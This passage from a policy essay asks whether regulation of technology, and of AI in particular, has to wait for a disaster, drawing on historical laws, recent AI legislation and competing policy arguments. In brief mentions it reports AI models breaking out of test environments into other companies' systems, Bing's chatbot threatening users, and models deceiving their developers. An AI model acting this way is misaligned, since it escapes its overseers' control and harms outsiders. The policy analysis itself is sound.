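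A foreign example saves legislators work and helps them answer the objection that a law is impractical. It helped France in 1978. But Hesse passed its law without a model, and the United States took eight years to pass a radio act even with Britain's to copy.

Expert bodies were effective when they had the power to make decisions. The FCC could turn its staff's conclusions into a binding rule. Britain's two data protection inquiries could only make recommendations, which did not lead to legislation at the time. Willis Ware's American committee was also advisory, but Watergate helped build support for its recommendations.

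A concrete plan gives critics something to attack, as SAFARI did in France and the census did in Sweden. But a government can calm them by dropping the plan, as the US government did with the National Data Center.

Who pays for a regulation may matter more than how much it costs. The video rental law cost shops almost nothing and passed quickly. But a ban on genetic discrimination took thirteen years to pass, even though it should also have been cheap to obey because cases were rare. Sweden adopted an expensive system with little opposition because the burden fell mainly on a new public board.

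None of the eight conditions is necessary or sufficient. But for several early rules, somebody already had the legal power to make them. The archbishop had it, and so did the FCC and, for Regulation FD, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hoover lacked it and had to wait for Congress. Supporters of the crisis theory could reply that the SEC owed its powers to the crash of 1929. They would find it harder to explain the telephone, which Congress put under federal supervision in 1910 without a telephone disaster.

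The same powers explain the worst failure, the Weimar radio controls that Goebbels inherited. Utah's mistake did much less harm. The Geneva convention, by contrast, failed because Germany never joined.

### Technologies that nobody built

Decisions not to build something are harder to trace than laws because they often leave only an obscure file. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been collecting such decisions and described his early findings in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He looks for technologies that people at the time considered feasible or even inevitable, and tries to work out why someone delayed or dropped them. In an online comment, Maas put his list at about 160 candidates.

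Some cases of technological restraint are delays. Investors in England left mechanical sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases are deliberate, as when states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. Maas argues that people remember only the weapons that states built, so they underestimate how common restraint is. When they do hear of a cancelled project, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

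Few of his cases are information technologies. One is OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network, which a committee stopped. Another is the American military's ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at "machines that think" and lost its funding in the early 1990s. No law ended either project, and money or rivalry between officials was at least part of the reason. They therefore add little to the evidence on binding rules, but they are some evidence that a promising technology can be stopped.

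The method has other limits. A list of restrained technologies can't show how often restraint happens unless someone also counts the technologies that weren't restrained, because 160 cases would be a large share of 400 and a tiny share of 40,000. Motives are also hard to establish. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out after 1900 because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but batteries' short range would explain much of that by itself. Some of the restraint also came after harm. For example, the treaties against weather weapons followed their use in Vietnam. In a forum version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, he calls it an initial primer and says many of the cases need further analysis. He also thinks past restraint was easier where one institution owned the technology and it had no profitable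 uses during development, and he doubts that either is true of AI.

### How much a few cases can prove

The Mainz edict alone refutes the strict claim that regulation requires a disaster. Finding out what makes early regulation likely is much harder, because eight conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 256 ways, and seventeen laws cover at most seventeen of those combinations.

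Chance patterns are a serious problem with so few laws. If eight of sixteen laws were early and eight late, a condition present in eight of the sixteen but unrelated to timing would still appear in six or more of the early laws about 7% of the time. That result looks respectable for one condition, but someone who tests eight unrelated conditions has roughly a 42% chance of finding at least one that fits this well (1 − 0.934⁸).

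The laws are also not independent. The French act could follow the Swedish one, and the American radio law of 1912 implemented the Berlin convention, so neither pair counts as two full cases. Some of the judgements are also made in hindsight, since a historian decides whether an archbishop "felt threatened" after learning what he did.

A better study would start from technologies instead of laws. Researchers would list the technologies before checking which ones governments had regulated, then code the conditions without knowing the outcome, much as Hail and colleagues fixed their method before seeing the results. The list would include many machines like the typewriter, which spread through offices worldwide and which most governments never considered licensing.

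## Has AI law so far waited for harm?

By the end of 2025 the European Union, China, California and New York had all adopted binding rules for AI, although no AI system had killed large numbers of people in a single accident. Some of these rules were based mostly on forecasts of harm, and others followed injuries to particular people.

### Europe's forecast

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Companies that supply high-risk systems must test them, keep records and make sure a person can supervise them.

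The Commission had some evidence of harm. Its white paper of February 2020 cited research on face-analysis programs that misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority, partly relying on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits, but by then the Commission had already promised a law. Most of the uses on the high-risk list had no comparable record of harm, so the Act is mainly anticipatory.

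ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. National governments had already begun to draft clauses on general-purpose AI, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the EU as scrambling to modify the Act for generative models. The final text took effect in August 2024. It adds duties for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. ChatGPT drew legislators' attention as a focusing event does, but they were reacting to its capability, since it had harmed very few people by then.

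The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and delayed most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. These duties are the central part of the Act, and they will now start more than six and a half years after it was proposed, unless they are postponed again. The Act has weakened in much the way Coffee expects of laws passed after a crisis, although no crisis prompted it.

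The Act also seems to have missed the danger that a model could do harm before its release. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, the case fell into a legal grey zone. The drafters had assumed that a model becomes dangerous when someone sells it or puts it to use. The men who drafted the American drug bill of 1933 made a similar assumption about medicines.

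### A veto in California and two state laws

In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to guard against their models causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut a model down completely. No model had yet caused such harm. Wiener pointed instead to older technologies, arguing that legislators had acted too late on social media and data privacy.

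Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do, but as Collingridge pointed out, such evidence is hard to supply early in a technology's development. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, and a governor would be unlikely to say in a veto message if that had influenced him.

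Newsom had a point about the thresholds, because a model had to pass both and training was getting cheaper. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that price, the model would have been below the $100 million threshold, and the law would not have covered it.

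After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report of June 2025 drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies, which had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public, and recommended making AI developers disclose more. California's next bill, SB 53, roughly followed that advice by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), written while SB 53 was pending, describes a general shift in state bills from liability to transparency after the fight over SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

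Both laws concern "catastrophic risk", which California defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No such incident is on record, so both laws are anticipatory. Their reporting rules are less so, because the state definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. There is an exception for models that deceive their developers. If a model broke into a stranger's computers but hurt nobody, the incident might not qualify.

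### Laws with victims

In October 2023 boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Some of the girls and their parents went to Congress, and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act the following June. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

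California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, followed the suicide in February 2024 of a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida who had talked with a chatbot character for months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the chatbot that October and later testified for the bill. About two weeks before the final votes, another family sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for handling messages about suicide and to regularly remind users they know to be children that they are talking to software. On the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from many companion chatbots, so although the deaths made some law very likely, they did not determine how strict it would be.

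The EU's ban on "nudification" apps came fastest. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs on a huge scale. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, was already going through the EU's institutions, so legislators added the ban to it. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. The law that introduced this ban on a harm that had just occurred also postponed the duties based on predicted harms.

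| Law | Event that its supporters cited | Time from event to law | Earlier well-known case | Time from earlier case to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | School deepfakes, October 2023 | 19 months | Face-swapped pornography on Reddit, late 2017 | About 7½ years |
| SB 243 | Death in Florida, February 2024 | 20 months | Death in Belgium, reported March 2023 | About 2½ years |
| EU nudification ban | Grok images, around January 2026 | About 7 months | DeepNude app, June 2019 | About 7 years |

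All three laws look prompt if the delay is counted from the event that campaigners talked about, but two of them took about seven years from the first widely reported case. Fake nudes hurt people one at a time, which makes a poor focusing event, and laws against them passed when particular victims or a single notorious product drew attention to the problem. None of the three events was a disaster in the sense used here, because even the Grok images, which had many victims, mostly exposed something that had been possible for years.

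Lawmakers could also act quickly because they had existing text to work from. Members of Congress had proposed bills on intimate deepfakes before the school cases, and most states already had laws on real intimate images. The EU was fast because a suitable bill was already halfway through the legislative process. It also helped that nobody wanted to defend the conduct in public, as was the case with the 1988 video rental law.

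### China's rules and the early censors

China regulated synthetic media earlier than any of these places. It published its rules on "deep synthesis" in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT's release, and they took effect in January 2023. Providers of tools that alter a person's face or voice must tell customers to get that person's consent, realistic fakes need labels, and providers must verify their users' identities. These rules followed some harm. In 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao caused an outcry over privacy, and China first required labels on such material in rules that took effect in 2020.

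China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and the final version took effect that August. Content must reflect "core socialist values" and must not undermine state power. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before its public launch. Guidance from 2024 tells providers to write at least 2,000 test questions and to check that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered about 300 services.

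The Chinese rules closely resemble the Mainz edict of 1485 in some respects. In both cases, before the technology had caused any upheaval, an authority that didn't have to persuade an independent parliament demanded approval in advance, partly to protect its own position. The exemptions look similar too, since the archbishop left out Latin books and the Chinese rules leave out models that a company or laboratory doesn't offer to the public.

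The archbishop's examiners read each translation, but a popular chatbot writes millions of texts a day, so the Chinese state instead approves the system and makes the provider responsible for what it writes. That is closer to the English Crown's bargain with the Stationers' Company. The Chinese government also wants the industry to grow, and softened its draft rules to help. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final rules call for effective measures to make it more so. Some of the provisions, on consent and personal data, would look ordinary in a European law. China's rules combine press censorship with consumer protection, and they came early mainly because of the censorship.

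### What the incidents of 2026 found waiting

Beginning in July 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks about another break-in, from May, without disclosing it.

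No injuries have come to light, so these were not disasters. They better fit the definition of a scandal, because much of the anger was about companies losing control of their models and, in one case, keeping it quiet.

Congress already had a draft bill when these events happened. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release because of its skill at attacking computer systems. Parekh reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill on safety testing the same day. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also says that Washington's attitude changed with that announcement. As with ChatGPT, the trigger was a model's capability.

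A longer draft, the Great American AI Act, followed on 4 June. Its most disputed feature, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), was a three-year preemption of state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft included several older bipartisan bills and could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework so far but still worse than nothing, because of what it would do to the states.

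Its core became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the speed of the move from draft to bill, which took seven weeks. The incident can't explain that speed, because the news broke in the same week the bill was introduced. Trahan's staff dated their *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) 21 July, and the printed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bears a stamp from the next morning. The incident also had little effect on the bill's content. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". FPF had noted that the June draft lacked the single-incident condition in the state laws, so the sponsors moved closer to California's wording during those seven weeks.

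The sponsors' stated reasons also suggest that the FRONTIER Act was not mainly a reaction to the breakout. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes six members, and only Erin Houchin mentions it. Obernolte and Trahan talk about how fast AI is advancing. Ted Lieu's bill of the same day, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down, is closer to a reaction. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu on the need to prevent "catastrophic harm", and Parekh says Lieu filed the bill after the Hugging Face breach and couldn't find enough support.

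### A summer without a vote

By September the incidents had become the main argument for a law. Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for a response to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), campaigners told the Senate that voluntary agreements were not enough. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) mentioned "rogue collusive AI agents" but gave equal weight to an older failure, the decade in which Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves. Wiener had made the same argument about social media two years earlier.

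None of this produced a floor vote. Saxena found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Gold expected a bipartisan Senate bill within days (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026), and Stan described a draft with a legal duty of care, a power to stop releases and a clause overriding state laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A month later, Hashim and Irwin reported that a bill from Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar was still a long way from a deal (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee in charge, thought a vote would probably have to wait until 2027.

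Congress had plenty of draft bills but lacked floor time and agreement between the parties. The law on genetic discrimination stalled for the same reasons until an election changed who controlled the timetable. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, and the new members take their seats in January.

The White House acted first, though not with a law. On 29 September Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The week before, he had told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that a task force followed soon afterwards, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

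On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting covered in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the schedule in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), outside auditors are to be in place by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the accord isn't regulation as defined here. In 1938 a promise from CBS was enough for the FCC to drop the matter of the Martian broadcast. The accord hasn't led lawmakers to drop AI regulation so far, and the toughest bills appeared after it.

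### The bills on the table in December

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer also cited the incidents. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said only that companies should do their homework before release. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

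| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | One |

The incidents probably did shape these texts. In July, FRONTIER's sponsors had listed audits, published frameworks and incident reports among its requirements, but no power to block a model. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, and would require tests before a company uses a model internally. Both provisions match what went wrong in the summer. Another clause, which would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, has a different origin. In a public statement in July, more than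 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked for help with pacing AI development, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents a separate bill, on monitoring self-improving AI, as a direct response to that statement.

The election may also explain some of the change. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new FRONTIER Act, and a Democrat who expects their party to win a majority has less need to offer Republicans a clause overriding state laws. Because the incidents happened in the same few months, nobody can separate their effect from the election's.

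It is also too soon to say that the incidents failed to speed up a law. Fewer than five months had passed by early December, and Congress took longer than that after both the elixir deaths and the *Republic* collision. Whichever bill passes, its effects may come late. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the new Congress passed the bill in its first week, those measures would not start until the summer of 2028.

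## Must rules for advanced AI wait for a disaster?

The AI laws passed before any disaster don't bind developers worldwide. Some people think global rules will probably require a crisis and that governments should prepare for one. Others want legislators to wait for better evidence, and still others think delay is the main danger.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, make the fullest case for preparing. In a March 2026 paper, they argue that no summit, however well designed, will produce binding global rules under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it gains little from one. China won't let outside inspectors see the weights of its models (the numbers that store what a model has learned), so nobody could verify a treaty. Smaller countries mostly want investment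 and access to the technology. The United Nations works by consensus and can rarely override its members on technology. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to carry out the AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

A crisis could briefly weaken these obstacles, because refusing to cooperate would suddenly be worse for governments than cooperating. In the paper's account, lasting rules then depend on four factors. Leaders have to frame the event as a shared threat, not as one company's mistake. Somebody needs recognised authority to act quickly. Governments need existing pathways, such as a treaty body or an emergency law, because crises rarely create new ones. And the main players' incentives have to stay aligned after the shock wears off.

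The paper draws these factors from three crises:

| Crisis | Scale | What changed nationally | What changed internationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | Bailouts, then laws such as Dodd-Frank | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III bank standards |
| WannaCry attack, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Britain centralised its response to cyber crises | Clearer norms, few new rules |
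| Covid-19 | More than 7 million recorded deaths | Each country went its own way | A weak Pandemic Agreement |

The financial crisis got the strongest international response. It hurt all the major economies at once, specialists understood how one bank's failure spreads to others, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. WannaCry, ransomware that locked people's files and demanded payment, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. An independent researcher stopped it the same evening by buying a domain name. Britain reorganised its emergency response, but no international body had jurisdiction over the attack. During the pandemic, governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

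These cases help explain why some crises lead to stronger rules than others. They can't show that global rules need a crisis, because all three involved one. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for their differences in scale and response, and did not compare them with treaties that governments agreed in calmer conditions, such as the Berlin radio convention of 1906. Another of the paper's examples suggests that global rules don't always need a new disaster. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used for cooling that also warm the climate. An American-led draft had been ready for years, and it passed once enough governments supported it.

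The three crises also produced little binding international law. The Basel standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own laws, and important promises in the Pandemic Agreement, such as fair access to vaccines, are non-binding. Chernobyl supports the paper's argument better, though the paper discusses it only briefly. Five months after the accident, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other deal with them. Both drew on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985.

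Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to do the most to bring about rules if it hurts every major power about equally and has an undisputed cause. An AI disaster might not meet those conditions. If an American company's model crippled hospitals in China, the two governments would probably spend months arguing about blame, as they did over Covid.

The paper recommends that governments prepare for a crisis by drafting treaties in modules that they can combine to suit it, and by agreeing on "red lines" that would trigger a joint response. It also recommends that they give their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, a formal role in emergencies, and that officials set up hotlines and rehearse. Developers should build in shutdown mechanisms and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts producing something dangerous. Wilkinson and colleagues call this approach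 "second-best" and would prefer governments to agree on rules before a crisis.

Much of this preparation would itself be regulation, so a parliament that followed the advice would have to pass binding rules before the disaster. A safety institute can demand a company's data in an emergency only if a law already allows it, and a shutdown mechanism that nobody has to install may not be there when officials need it. A later government can also misuse emergency powers, as happened with German radio. The paper therefore recommends judicial limits and public scrutiny. Romano would add that a prepared text may solve the wrong problem. Writing a treaty in modules reduces that danger but does not remove it.

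### What the executives and the public think

An AI chief executive told Stuart Russell that governments would not act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive had a reason to want them to act. In his interview with Gardels, Russell explains that an executive who stopped releasing models until someone had solved the problem of controlling them would lose his investors and his job. He adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Only a government could make all the companies stop at once. At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Russell himself predicted that only a disaster like Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, thinks such a catastrophe is only a matter of time, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for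 a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026).

Computer scientists and executives are well placed to say what AI might do, but they have no special knowledge of how legislatures behave. The executives could also help prove the prediction wrong, but Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals, as several did with California's 2024 bill. If companies fight every bill until a disaster makes that embarrassing, they will be part of the reason strong rules wait for a disaster.

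The strategy of preparing for a crisis also assumes that an AI incident would change what voters want. There is little direct evidence on this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% said they were optimistic or excited. A single survey can't show how an incident changes opinion. To measure that, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after an incident, or give a randomly chosen group an account of one and compare its answers with everyone else's.

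*Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) gives a commentator's impression that safety fears have taken over public debate about AI at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. In September 2026 the triggers were the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If alarm does return every year, it is a poor predictor of legislation, because any law that passes will follow a recent episode.

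### Waiting for better evidence

Early rules can go wrong. Chesterman cites a 1984 American computer-crime law. Read literally, it threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting personal websites on an office computer, and the Supreme Court did not clearly reject the broadest reading until 2021. Utah's digital signature law did less damage only because hardly anyone used it.

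In a 2024 article, seventeen researchers argued that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding, and that "highly committal" measures should meet a high standard of evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which several of them also wrote, adds that policy should help to produce the evidence. It suggests that where experts disagree about a risk, governments should look for ways to speed up research on it.

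Policymakers can get evidence about AI's dangers before anyone is harmed. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, comparisons with past technologies and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave as evidence. They point out that we can predict the enormous harm a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They ask policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what he could find with a search engine, restricting the chatbot will save few lives. If it also corrects his mistakes in the laboratory, the added risk may be large, and researchers can test for that without poisoning anyone.

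The best argument for patience is that harm may come slowly enough for legislators to learn from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, adopt AI decades after it is invented. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials.

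Kapoor and colleagues also warn that protecting existing arrangements has drawbacks. They mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They want societies to get better at withstanding harm, a defence they call the most neglected, instead of relying mainly on making the models safe. They don't say or imply that rules must wait for a disaster.

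However, slow adoption delays only the harms that come through adoption. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, before any customer had used the models. Criminals can also use AI in an attack without waiting for institutions to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want defences that work despite this.

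### Rules that produce evidence

The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence an "evidence dilemma". The California report quotes it at length. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared". This is nearly the same as the Collingridge dilemma, except that Collingridge thought late control would be difficult, while the experts warn that a sudden jump in AI's abilities could make it impossible.

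Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent that evidence from emerging. Companies choose what to disclose, and after Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some dangers also do no visible harm before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades arguing that more research was needed before they were regulated.

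Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that they did not disclose in it. They should have done so, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

The more useful part of the paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules will produce the missing evidence.

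One list of fifteen rules for advanced AI includes registering the largest models with the government, assessing their risks, letting outsiders check the assessment, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. According to the same source, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since adopted several of them for large developers.

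Casper and colleagues' best evidence that companies won't volunteer information about their products' risks is ordinary legal advice. Lawyers tell engineers not to describe a product's dangers in an email, because a court may later read it. A company that must document its risks can't protect itself by keeping no records. They also argue that courts could compare one developer's documents with its competitors', which would put pressure on careless developers.

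They answer the complaint that this would burden developers by noting that the leading companies had already promised to do much of it. They respond to the fear that reporting rules lead to stricter ones by arguing that legislators would go further only if they found the information persuasive.

These replies are good, but they understate the problems with process rules. Sweden's Data Act was a process rule, and its permits became so burdensome that the country had to simplify the system. Researchers still dispute whether American financial disclosure rules helped investors. Someone also has to understand the reports, which the FCC's staff struggled to do in the 1960s. The two kinds of rule also overlap. A safety test is a process rule, but if a company may not release a model without passing it, as in Schiff's MONITOR bill, the test limits what the company may do.

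The two camps nevertheless agree on several policies. The California report also recommends transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) describes similar agreement with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses humans. Both sides wanted independent audits and transparency from developers. The camps still disagree about whether governments should limit what companies build or release before anyone has been hurt.

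### How much is an early rule worth?

Simple arithmetic helps to locate that dispute. Suppose that a rule would prevent a share e of the harm from an AI disaster, and that the chance of the disaster is π. If it happens, society can recover with probability q, at a loss of R. Otherwise it suffers an irrecoverable loss, I. Acting early pays if the rule costs less than

e × π × [q × R + (1 − q) × I]

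With the invented values e = 0.3, π = 0.2, R = 100 and I = 10,000, the limit is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 if every disaster is recoverable. If one disaster in ten is irrecoverable, the expected loss from a disaster rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090, and the limit rises to 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,090 = 65.4.

| Chance that society can recover (q) | Highest cost worth paying | Part that comes from irrecoverable harm |
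|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 99% | 11.9 | 6 |
| 90% | 65.4 | 60 |

Even a 1% chance that the damage is permanent roughly doubles the value of the rule. Relying on a crisis is also dangerous because, at q = 90%, one disaster in ten would leave nobody able to use the treaty diplomats had prepared. The chief executive who called a second Chernobyl the best case was hoping the first disaster would be recoverable.

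The formula depends on π and q, which nobody knows. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI isn't meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. The limit also depends heavily on I. Multiplying I by ten raises the limit from 65.4 to 605.4, so anyone who names a large enough loss can justify almost any rule. A rule may also make a disaster more likely, as the Bubble Act did. In that case e is negative, and a huge irrecoverable loss is a reason not to adopt the rule.

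The most important omission is that legislators who wait may learn to write a better rule. Suppose that an early rule would prevent 30% of the harm and a later one 50%, but that 40% of the danger falls in the years before the later rule passes. The later rule then prevents half of the remaining 60%, which is 30% of the total, the same as the early one. Waiting prevents more harm only if less than 40% of the danger falls in those years. The size of the irrecoverable loss doesn't affect this comparison, because a larger loss raises the value of both rules in proportion. The better choice depends on how soon the danger comes and how much legislators learn in the meantime.

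Legislators could also pass the early rule and replace it when they know more. That would prevent 42% of the harm (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), of which the early rule accounts for 12 percentage points. At q = 90% the expected harm is 218 (0.2 × 1,090), so adding the early rule prevents about 26 (0.12 × 218). If every disaster were recoverable, it would prevent only 2.4. The case for acting early therefore depends on being able to replace the first rule. It also depends on that rule not interfering with learning, which is a reason to start with rules that require companies to report.

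### How AI differs from earlier technologies

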